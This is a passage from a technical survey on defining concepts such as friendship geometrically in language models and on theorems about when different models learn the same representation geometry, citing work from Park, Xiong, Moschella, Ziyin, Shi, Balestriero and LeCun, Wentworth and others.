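"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical, such as singular and plural, and others included male and female or pairs of languages. For each pair of words, the paper computed the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and checked how well the omitted pair agreed with it. The pairs agreed much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The paper's inner product also converts a direction among words into one that can be added to the text vector. Adding the male-to-female direction at "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely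 next word, while the odds of "King" against "king" barely changed.

Friendship fits this definition badly. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no specific pairs of words, and that a single pair can express several concepts at once. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the approach does not extend naturally to features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For friendship, "friend" and "stranger" also differ in familiarity, "friend" and "enemy" in hostility, and "friend" and "colleague" in formality. Averaging the three differences would give a direction, but it is hard to say which concept that direction would represent. For two models with different vocabularies, the covariance would also be computed over different lists of words, so angles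 would not be defined in quite the same way in both.

### Vectors, polytopes and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. "Animal" is one, and Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give a definition that covers it. They start by whitening the word vectors, which means centring them on zero and rescaling the space so that they spread equally in all directions:

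$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Ordinary angles in the whitened space are the angles of the causal inner product. An attribute $w$ comes with a set $\mathcal{Y}(w)$ of the words that have it. In the ideal case there is a direction $u_w$ of length 1 such that

$$u_w^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y}(w),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

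Every animal word must have the same product $b_w$. If "dog" had a larger product than "cat", adding the animal direction to a text vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", and the direction would partly represent dogs. The constant also gives the direction a length, so the concept becomes a vector $\ell_w = b_w u_w$, and such vectors can be added and subtracted.

Hierarchy then corresponds to perpendicular vectors. Adding the animal vector should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ has to be perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}$. A category with several members is a polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. If the members exclude one another and the model can mix them in any proportions, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

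*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* takes its word lists from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. WordNet yielded 957 attributes with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. The paper fits a vector for each attribute to 80 per cent of its words, and the remaining words had projections close to the predicted value. The step from each category to its parent was also roughly perpendicular to the step from the parent to the grandparent, as the theory predicts. The final version of the paper adds tests on LLaMA-3.

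In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) showed that much of this structure appears even when the vectors do not represent a shared concept. They found the same right angles and simplices in made-up categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and again after replacing the model's trained word vectors with random ones. This is partly because two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular when $d$ is large. Their cosine typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to perpendicular. A handful of random points in such a space will also almost always be the corners of a simplex.

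The right angles are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy. The words left out of the fitting are better evidence, because the animal direction also picked out unseen animals. There is no reason to expect the same of a direction fitted to "toaster", "penguin" and other members of an arbitrary list.

Words for joy came out perpendicular to the direction for sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This follows from the definition, which assigns zero to every word outside the set. The finding is more awkward for friendship because words for rivalry would score zero on it, the same as "molasses". The definition also makes "acquaintance" and "soulmate" equally good examples of friendship if both are in the set. Friendship, kinship and rivalry cannot form a simplex under it, since a cousin can be both a friend and a rival. The definition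 still holds under any invertible linear map of the word vectors, provided that the text vectors change to match, because whitening reduces such a map to a rotation. But whitening applies only to the model's final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open problem.

### Half-spaces and the lattice of concepts

Word lists define a concept by its instances. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) also uses attributes, following formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. A concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attribute set contains every attribute the objects share, and the object set contains every object that has all of those attributes. "Bird of prey", for instance, pairs eagles and hawks with flying and hunting.

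To find such concepts in a model, Xiong gives each attribute $m$ a direction $d_m$ and a threshold. Objects whose projection on $d_m$ exceeds the threshold have the attribute, so each attribute cuts the space in two. Under mild conditions a shift of the whole space brings all the thresholds to zero, and a concept with the attributes in a set $Y$ is then the region where the half-spaces overlap:

$$R(Y) = \{v : v \cdot d_m \ge 0 \text{ for all } m \in Y\}.$$

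Suppose friendship has the attributes mutual, voluntary and affectionate, and rivalry has the attributes mutual and competitive. The meet of the two concepts has all four attributes and covers cases such as two friends who compete at chess. Their join, the narrowest concept that includes both, has only the attribute they share, mutual. An ordering in which every pair of concepts has a meet and a join, as this one does, is called a lattice. Because real attributes have no sharp boundaries, Xiong replaces the sharp thresholds with a score between 0 and 1.

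The attribute directions come from labelled objects. Xiong represents an object by the average of the model's last-layer vectors for its synonyms, then computes the means $\mu_\pm$ and covariances $\Sigma_\pm$ of the objects with and without the attribute:

$$d_m = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Without the term $\lambda I$, these directions would transform exactly as probes should, and every invertible linear map would preserve membership in a region. The term keeps the calculation stable when there are few examples, but it applies equally to all directions, so a stretched copy of a model can give different regions. Yao and colleagues observe the same for probes that penalise large weights. With the term, only rotations, reflections and shifts are sure to preserve membership.

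Xiong tested the proposal on five parts of WordNet. Three were physical (animals, plants and food) and two were abstract (events and cognition), which makes this one of the few formal definitions tested on abstract nouns. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write a list for each part and mark which objects had which attributes. Xiong concludes that the models encode concept lattices. But because a language model supplied the labels, a good score shows in part that language models agree with one another about, for example, which things have feathers. The result would depend even more on the labeler's judgment for friendship, because people disagree about whether friendship has to be mutual and the labeler would have to choose an answer before the test.

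### Convex regions

Polytopes and intersections of half-spaces are both convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. In his theory of conceptual spaces, Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or brightness. If two shades are both red, any shade between them is red too. Convexity makes a concept easier to learn, because a few examples at the edges determine what lies in between.

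In symbols, if $x$ and $y$ belong to the concept, so does $(1-s)x + sy$ for every $s$ from 0 to 1. Invertible linear maps and shifts send straight lines to straight lines, so they preserve convexity. But convexity only restricts which regions can be concepts, and regions for molasses and friendship can both be convex. To pick out particular regions, Gärdenfors adds prototypes, or ideal examples, and assigns each point to the nearest one. These regions are convex, but their borders depend on distances, which invertible linear maps can change. The point (0.45, 0.2) in model A is closer to friendship than to kinship, but its counterpart in model C, (1.35, 0.2), is closer to kinship.

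One test for convexity in a trained network takes two inputs with the same label and checks whether the points on the straight line between their activation vectors would also get that label. Another links each input to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path through these links between two inputs with the same label, and counts how many inputs on the path share it. Some convexity is automatic in the last layer, because the text vectors $\lambda$ for which a word $y$ scores higher than every other word $y'$ are those that satisfy $\lambda^\top(\gamma(y) - \gamma(y')) > 0$ for each $y'$. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the intersection of half-spaces is convex. Tests on earlier layers are therefore more informative.

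A region suits a concept whose vector changes with context, because it can contain all the resulting points. To test whether friendship is convex, one would need many passages that people had labelled as describing friendship or not, and a way to decide what lies between a childhood friendship and a friendship by letter. Colours have a physical scale, so one can produce an intermediate shade. One can also average the activation vectors of two passages about friendship, but there may be no passage that produces the average.

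### Similarities to anchors

The remaining definition dispenses with the model's own axes. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, take inputs $a_1, \dots, a_k$ as anchors and describe every other input $x$ by its cosine with each of them:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big),$$

where $e_x$ is the model's vector for $x$. The resulting profile has $k$ entries in every model, however many neurons the models have, and its third entry always refers to the third anchor.

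Cosines stay the same under rotation, reflection and a uniform change of scale. They change when the whole space is stretched unevenly or shifted, though many networks centre their activations anyway. With kinship and trust as anchors and trust at (1, ½), the profile of friendship is (0, 0.89) in models A and B, (0, 0.99) in model C and (0, 0.45) in model D. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) proposes whitening here too, which would remove the effect of stretching but have the drawback described for the causal inner product. The pairing of anchors has to come from outside. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the method, starts from such a correspondence between the two spaces.

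Moschella and colleagues first compared two older sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. For about 20,000 words and 300 random anchors, the average cosine between a word's profiles in the two sets was 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the word itself. The lists of each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets agreed less closely. The number of neighbours in common, divided by the number of distinct words across both lists, averaged between 0.34 and 0.39. The raw coordinates scored practically zero on every measure, but they are a weak baseline because nobody would expect the axes of two separate spaces to match.

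A more demanding test is whether a classifier trained on one model's profiles works on another's. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones using a language model for English, then connected to a model for another language without further training. The anchors were either English reviews paired with machine translations or pairs of matching sentences from Wikipedia.

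| Language model supplying the input | Raw vectors | Profiles, translated reviews | Profiles, Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no transfer) | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, on a scale to 100. Raw vectors did about as well as guessing, while profiles preserved most of the accuracy for Spanish and much less for Japanese. The Wikipedia anchors worked even though the inputs were product reviews, so anchors don't have to come from the same subject as the inputs.

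Transfer between architectures gave similar results, but profiles seem to carry broad distinctions between models better than fine ones. A classifier trained on profiles from one image model to sort photographs into 20 broad classes scored 91.9 with that model and 84.3 with a smaller one. With the 1,000 narrow classes of ImageNet, the scores for the same two models were 78.9 and 48.3. A definition of friendship needs fine distinctions because it has to separate friendship from companionship, alliance and affection.

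The method is easy to apply to friendship. One chooses anchors such as trust, kinship and rivalry, presents them to both models in the same way, and compares the two resulting lists of numbers. This requires no list of opposites or table of attributes. But the result depends on the anchors, and a set without trust or affection could give friendship and business partnership almost the same profile.

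### What geometry leaves out

These definitions mostly describe where a concept lies. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) lists thirteen operations that people and machines perform with concepts, such as judging similarity, combining concepts and drawing conclusions, and rates how directly ten kinds of mathematics support each one. Geometry does well on similarity, analogy, categorisation, discrimination and learning. It has no built-in means of communication, grounding (connecting a concept to something outside the system) or inference, and it supports composition only with additional structure.

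For example, the positions of "friendship" and "false" don't determine where "false friendship" should be. Adding the two vectors would suggest something that is partly friendship, which a false friendship is not. The geometry also doesn't justify inferring "Ana would probably help Ben move house" from "Ana is Ben's friend". A model may well get both right, but that would be because of what its later layers do with the vectors.

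Shani compares geometry with probability, information theory, logic, graphs, algebra, category theory, dynamical systems, optimisation and game theory. She rates how directly each framework supports thirteen operations. The ratings are her own judgements, and a poor rating does not mean that the operation is impossible. In her ratings, logic, algebra and category theory support composition directly, only logic supports inference directly, and only probability supports grounding directly. Logic, however, has no natural notion of graded similarity. No framework supports all thirteen operations without additions, and Shani calls for hybrids. Xiong's lattice is a step towards one, since it obtains the logical operations of meet and join from geometric regions. Natural latents, variables that capture the information which different parts of the data share, define a concept through probability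 and information, without geometry.

### A universal recipe and a universal object

Each definition in this section is universal in the sense that one can apply the same procedure, such as subtracting averages, fitting a polytope or computing a profile, to any model that accepts the inputs. The results may differ between models, just as the rule "the highest mountain in the country" gives Mount Fuji in Japan and Ben Nevis in Britain.

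Yao and colleagues give a condition that a good recipe should meet. If $\phi$ is a model's representation, $F$ the recipe and $g$ any permitted transformation, then

$$F(g \cdot \phi) = g \cdot F(\phi).$$

Transforming the space and then applying the recipe must give the same result as applying the recipe and then transforming the object. This is the invariance requirement for a universal definition, restricted to the case where the second model is a transformed copy of the first. The condition guarantees nothing about models that are not transformed copies of each other. For example, subtracting averages satisfies it for every invertible linear map, yet the friendship vector could lie near the trust vector in one model and near the money vector in another.

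Comparing two models' directions, polytopes or regions takes a further step, because the objects lie in different spaces. A researcher could estimate a transformation between the spaces from many other concepts, apply it to the first model's vector for friendship and measure how close the result is to the second model's vector. Profiles and lattices don't need this step because their entries refer to named anchors and attributes, so two models could return identical objects. The word vectors of Moschella and colleagues came fairly close to this, but that result is an average over 20,000 words, of which friendship was only one.

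Permitting more transformations does not by itself make a recipe's results agree. As more models count as copies of one another, fewer facts about friendship hold in all of them, and in the three-word vocabulary under the causal inner product, none did. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a claim by the largest class of transformations under which it holds.

The architecture sets a minimum for that class. In an attention block, the model compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors through their inner products, so one can apply an invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys without changing any output. The angle between two keys can therefore differ between two settings of the weights that compute exactly the same function. This change does not affect the running sum that passes from layer to layer, so angles there are safer to interpret. Even so,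 Yao and colleagues hold that someone who measures an angle in one trained model learns only about that model until the same angle turns up in others from separate training runs.

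## Theorems on when two models must learn the same geometry

A theorem could replace some of that measuring. If every model that meets certain conditions must learn the same geometry, an angle measured in one is the same in the others, and a researcher only has to verify the conditions. Such theorems are about identifiability. A representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations if the data distribution determines it except for a transformation in that class. If a representation were identifiable up to rotation, the data would determine the distances from friendship to kinship and rivalry. Identifiability up to any invertible linear map guarantees much less, because such a map can change both distances and angles.

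### Equal predictions leave a linear map free

Roeder, Metz and Kingma worked out what follows when two models make the same predictions. Take two language models with the same vocabulary and the same number $k$ of dimensions in the last layer. Both compute probabilities from the inner products of text vectors and word vectors, the first with $\lambda(x)$ and $\gamma(y)$ and the second with $\lambda'(x)$ and $\gamma'(y)$. Suppose that after every text they give every word the same probability. Then they also agree on the log-odds of any word $y$ against a reference word $y_0$:

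$$\lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(y)-\gamma(y_0)\big) = \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)} = \lambda'(x)^\top\big(\gamma'(y)-\gamma'(y_0)\big).$$

Now choose $k$ words whose differences from $y_0$ point in $k$ independent directions in both models, and write those differences as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. The equation becomes $L^\top\lambda(x) = L'^\top\lambda'(x)$, and therefore

$$\lambda(x) = A\,\lambda'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top.$$

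The matrix $A$ is the same for every text. In effect, the two models share the $k$ log-odds as coordinates for texts, and each model's own coordinates are a linear transformation of these.

The argument does not restrict $A$ to rotations, so it does not determine distances. One model's text vectors can be a stretched copy of the other's, as model C's are of model A's. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) derives the same limit from the training objective. With enough dimensions, a model that minimises the next-word loss has inner products equal to the true log-probabilities plus a constant for each text. This again determines the text vectors only up to an invertible linear map, so further training on that loss alone would not determine whether friendship is closer to kinship or to rivalry.

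The theorem covers only the last layer, and real pairs of models usually don't meet its assumptions about vocabulary and width. It also assumes equal predictions, while good models make only similar ones. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with nearly equal predictions can have dissimilar representations.

An example with a three-word vocabulary shows how. Suppose two models give each text two coordinates, the log-odds of "friend" and of "paladin", each against "stranger". The models agree on the first coordinate. The second varies between −20 and −16 in both, but in one model it depends on how old-fashioned the text is and in the other on the text's length. The probability of "paladin" never exceeds about one in nine million in either model, so their predictions are practically identical even though their second coordinates are unrelated. This is possible because the training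 loss weights words by how often they occur, while the geometry can depend just as much on words that almost never occur.

### What the training procedure adds

If the outputs determine a representation only up to a linear map, something else in the training must determine which map the model learns. Consider a tiny network that multiplies each of two inputs by a first weight and then by a second, and must output six times each input. It can use √6 for all four weights, or it can use 3 and then 2 for the first input and 1 and then 6 for the second. The outputs are identical, but the middle layer scales both inputs equally with the equal weights and stretches one axis three times as much as the other with the unequal weights.

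In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), Ziyin and Chuang identified a force that favours balanced solutions. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Because batches differ, they keep pushing the weights around even near a solution, which on average acts like a small penalty on solutions where the pushes are large. In the tiny network, the squared size of the push for one input is proportional to the sum of the two squared weights, which is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 3 and 2, and 12 for √6 and √6. The noise therefore drives the weights towards balance.

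The theorem concerns deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, set between two fixed invertible matrices. Two layers count as perfectly aligned if their inner products match up to one constant:

$$c_0\, h_A(x_1)^\top h_A(x_2) = h_B(x_1)^\top h_B(x_2).$$

Most solutions that minimise the loss fail this test, but Ziyin and Chuang show that the minimum of the loss plus the noise penalty passes it. At that minimum, every layer of one such network matches every layer of another up to rotation and scale, even when the two differ in width, depth and training data. No one has observed a match this strong in practice, and the proof requires the networks to be linear, which no useful network is. The proof also suggests at least six ways the result can fail, including when the two networks' training data are unrelated and when each training step uses all the data at once,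 which removes the noise.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove what happens without noise. They study a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix $E$ to get a representation and by a matrix $W$ to reconstruct the input. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix

$$C = EE^\top - W^\top W$$

never changes during training. In the tiny network, the corresponding quantity is the difference between the two squared weights for each input. A run that starts with a difference of 5 ends at 3 and 2, and one that starts at −35 ends at 1 and 6. The starting weights, which are random, thus decide how unevenly the representation stretches.

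More data cannot remove this difference between runs. Shi and colleagues prove that the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two runs is almost surely below 1. CKA is a score from 0 to 1 that compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs, and it equals 1 only if the tables match up to scale. Training with either weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, or tied weights, where $W = E^\top$, selects a single geometry for a given training sample.

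Their autoencoder experiments largely matched the predictions. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more samples.

Image classifiers were less obedient. Shi and colleagues gave networks for small photographs a linear last stage, trained them on 25,000 or 250,000 images, and wrote down their predictions before the runs. With weight decay and the larger set, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances and on neighbours, as the theorem suggests. Several other predictions failed:

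- Without weight decay, neighbours were supposed to agree unreliably. They agreed in all 96 pairs at 250,000 images.
- Small starting weights were supposed to make agreement reliable at 250,000 images. They did not when the optimiser used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and creates an imbalance of its own.
- When the last stage followed something close to gradient flow, balanced or small starting weights were supposed to make distances agree at both sizes. This happened in one of the four combinations.

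The mechanism is present in these networks, since the imbalance left over from the start of training measurably increased the disagreement between runs, but it wasn't the only source of disagreement. The linear theorem gives a good reason to expect weight decay to help, but it can't reliably predict how closely two particular networks will agree.

### One table of co-occurrences

The theorems so far compare models whose inputs are of the same kind. Huh and colleagues wanted an argument that also covers a model of images and a model of text, and they based it on which events occur together. Their idealised learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs that chance put together. If it does this as well as possible, its inner products satisfy

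$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + c.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and $\log 4$ if they occur together four times that often.

Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events share either. The probability of seeing two images together is then the probability of the two events, and so is the probability of reading the two sentences together. Both learners recover the same table, apart from the constant. The constant drops out of the distances, because

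$$\lVert f(x_a) - f(x_b)\rVert^2 = K(x_a,x_a) + K(x_b,x_b) - 2K(x_a,x_b),$$

where $K$ is the table of inner products. The two models therefore agree on every distance. The network also needs enough dimensions to hold the table, and the table has to be one that inner products can produce.

The one-to-one assumption is the weak point, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that text distinguishes two friends embracing from two siblings embracing, but photographs of the two events look alike. Each kind of embrace has probability 0.1, as does a family dinner. If the events were independent, each embrace would occur with a dinner with probability 0.01. Suppose the actual probabilities are 0.005 for the friends and 0.035 for the siblings. The text model's table then has the entries $\log 0.5$ and $\log 3.5$, or about −0.69 and 1.25. The image model's table has a single entry for both embraces.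 Together they have probability 0.2 and occur with a dinner with probability 0.04, compared with 0.02 under independence, so the entry is $\log(0.04/0.02)$, or about 0.69. The two models therefore recover different tables, and the image model's table cannot represent the difference between friendship and kinship.

The choice of objective matters even when no information is lost. Shi and colleagues analyse a finite world in which the chance that $x'$ is the partner of $x$ grows exponentially with their true similarity $K_\star(x,x')$, divided by a constant $t$. They compare two standard contrastive losses, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. With unlimited data, and under a condition that balances the probabilities, the InfoNCE learner recovers the true squared distances $D$, while the spectral learner recovers

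$$g_t(D) = 2\big(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\big).$$

This function always increases, so both learners order distances the same way and give every point the same neighbours. But the function also flattens out, which distorts ratios. With $t = ½$, squared distances of 1 and 4 become about 1.26 and 1.96, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6. If the squared distance from friendship to rivalry is four times that from friendship to kinship, only one of the two learners preserves that ratio.

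Simulations in this finite world closely matched the theorem, but the two learners needed very large samples to agree on the full order of distances among eight test inputs. They never agreed with up to about 270 million examples, and agreed in 94 of 96 pairs with about 17 billion. With a trillion examples, their distances still differed by the predicted amount.

Trained models often match on neighbours but not on distances. The theorem suggests that they may have learned the same relation and bent it differently, but this rarely explains much of the mismatch in the 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model that Shi and colleagues tested. They first fitted the best straight-line relation between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve. The curve explained a further 0.04 per cent of the discrepancy in the typical pair at middle layers and 0.12 per cent at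 the last layer.

### Two observations of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun also start from pairs of observations, but they prove agreement for an objective that researchers use in practice. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder to give similar vectors to the two members of a positive pair, such as two crops of one photograph. A second term in the objective stops the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

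Their world has finitely many states $z$. Each kind of data, or modality, renders a state as an observation $g_m(z)$, and no two states look the same. The theorem then has two conditions. The positive pairs of all modalities must link the same states with the same probabilities, and the best encoder of those states must be unique up to rotation. If both hold, there is one embedding $h^\star$ of the world such that the encoder $f_m$ of every modality satisfies

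$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\, h^\star(z)$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q_m$. The proof is short. Because no two states look the same, an observation is only another name for its state. The image encoder and the text encoder therefore solve the same problem under different names, and a problem with one solution up to rotation gives them the same solution up to rotation.

The main task is to show when the solution is unique. Balestriero and LeCun prove a uniqueness result for encoders whose outputs have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. For these encoders, minimising the distance within positive pairs is equivalent to finding the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the matrix that records how often each pair of states occurs as a positive pair. These eigenvectors are the patterns over the states that vary least within positive pairs. The solution is unique up to rotation if the $k$th eigenvalue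 differs from the next.

A simple example has four equally likely scenes: two friends at a party, the same friends on a walk, two rivals at a party, and the same rivals on a walk. Each scene is paired with itself half the time, with the other scene of the same two people 40 per cent of the time, and with each remaining scene 5 per cent of the time. If a one-dimensional encoder gives friends +1 and rivals −1, the average squared distance within pairs is 0.4. If it gives parties +1 and walks −1, the distance is 1.8. One-dimensional models trained on such pairs, whatever their modality, will learn to separate friendship from rivalry, up to a change of sign. With a second dimension, the solution is no longer unique because the next two eigenvalues are equal. One model may use that dimension to separate the friends' party from their walk, while another uses it to separate the rivals' party from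 theirs.

The theorem's informal version, that two models agree if their training pairs are two observations of one scene, is wrong if taken literally. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that if both members of a pair always come from the same state, no pair links different states. In the example, neither separating friends from rivals nor separating parties from walks then adds to the training loss, so one model can learn friendship and the other the setting, and no rotation turns one into the other. With 60 states and 8-dimensional representations, the set of equally good encoders has 436 dimensions, of which rotations of any one encoder account for 28.

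Li's objection does not refute the theorem, because the formal statement allows pairs to link different states and explicitly assumes uniqueness. But the objection shows that the pairs must also relate different scenes, in the same pattern for every modality and with a gap in the right place. Vague captions such as "a dog on a beach" might supply such links because they fit many photographs, but for the same reason they don't determine the scene, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. Balestriero and LeCun state that none of their experiments meets the hypotheses exactly.

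#### Wording, viewpoint and other nuisances

A second result in the same paper survives this objection. Every real observation contains details that the other modality cannot match, such as a caption's choice of words or a photograph's viewpoint. Let $\rho$ be the share of an encoder's output that the scene explains, between 0 and 1. For two encoders with $k$ dimensions,

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Qf_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)\rVert^2 \ \ge\ 2k\,\big(1 - \min(\rho_1, \rho_2)\big).$$

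Every dimension that an encoder uses for wording cannot contribute to agreement with images. The bound gives only a minimum level of disagreement. Li shows that two encoders can both have $\rho = 1$, which makes the bound zero, and still disagree as much as possible.

This gives a prediction about language models. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA in which each positive pair is the beginning of a document and the token that follows. The two share an author and a style, so the model should use dimensions to encode style and agree less with vision models. They call this a heuristic because the theorem covers a single encoder, while next-token prediction uses one encoder for texts and another for tokens.

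#### What the experiments found

The test of this prediction used small text encoders trained on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph. One encoder learned from pairs of different captions of the same photograph ("good views"), one from fragments of a single caption ("bad views"), and one from next-token prediction. None was trained on images. Each was compared with a separately trained image encoder by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, using ten neighbours. The overlap was 0.062 for good views, 0.047 for bad views and 0.042 for next-token prediction, against 0.010 by chance. Giving the next-token model two captions of each photograph in a row raised its score only to 0.043, so the extra information alone does not explain the advantage of good views.

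The estimated shares of scene content followed the same order. The scene explained 0.804 of the good-view encoder's leading 32 dimensions, 0.655 for bad views and 0.608 for next-token prediction. Short video clips have many frames as well as many captions, so they allowed a test of good views in both text and images. Good views of both gave an overlap of 0.067, good views of text alone 0.059, good views of images alone 0.043, and good views of neither 0.039.

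The larger experiments used the texts of up to 940 million web images. They compared each text model with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, on the 1,024 image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues had used.

| Text model | Parameters | Training | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 109 million | 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction | 109 million | 900 million samples | 0.111 |
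| Bad views | 109 million | 900 million samples | 0.088 |
| Good views | 109 million | 900 million samples | 0.184 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15–18 trillion tokens | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15–18 trillion tokens | 0.154 |

The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction is based on the first two rows, but the factor is unreliable. Balestriero and LeCun scored the next-token model only at the end of its run, and it may have reached 0.11 well before then. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, and each good-view sample contains three texts, so good views used only 14 times less text. Li sets the comparison aside as limited by its data. Comparisons at equal numbers of samples are more informative, and good views still score higher in them, with 0.184 against 0.111 in the table and 0.108 against 0.071 for a smaller encoder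 after 21.6 million samples.

The encoder's advantage over the 70-billion-parameter models needs careful interpretation, because two of the three texts for each web image came from an automatic captioner that uses a model trained on matched images and text. When paraphrases of the original web text replaced those captions, the good-view score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Much of the advantage therefore came from a system trained on images, even though the encoder itself was never given any. A fourth training run, with a heavier weight on the term that keeps vectors apart, also reached only 0.121.

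Balestriero and LeCun built an image captioner by mapping DINOv2's vectors into the text encoder's space and decoding them with a model trained only on text. They fitted the map on one collection of photographs and tested it on that collection and another. An unrestricted linear map scored slightly higher than a rotation on the first collection (0.531 against 0.504 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions) but clearly lower on the second (0.635 against 0.802). If the two spaces were related by an uneven stretch, the unrestricted map should have kept its lead. A rotation preserves distances, so its success on new photographs suggests that the two spaces share distances, at least roughly. However, a rotation also has fewer numbers to fit, so it is less likely to fit quirks of the first collection.

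They also tried an existing method that looks for the rotation without matched pairs, by comparing the shapes of the two point clouds. It worked well for the good-view encoder but failed in half of the runs for the next-token model trained on the same texts.

Photo captions are already grouped by the photograph they describe. With stories about friendship, someone would have to decide which ones describe the same relationship and which different relationships count as related. If two research groups paired the stories differently, they would be training their models on different worlds in the theorem's sense, and the theorem would give no reason to expect the same geometry.

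### Natural latents and the limits of translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, drop geometry altogether and ask when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, each explain their observations by means of latents, variables that they infer but do not observe. They make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use quite different latents. Two conditions do the work:

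- A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common.
- A latent satisfies redundancy if either observation alone is enough to determine it.

The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. When the mediating latent is held fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, but the redundant latent can still be computed from either one, with the same result. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the redundant latent must be fixed too.

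A natural latent satisfies both conditions. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's, whatever else his contains. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition on Alice's latent guarantees this. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of each only if each observation determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

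The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side satisfies redundancy approximately, because it is nearly always the same in both batches. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first, compared with 1 bit if both sides were equally likely. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about the majority side, about 0.12 bits.

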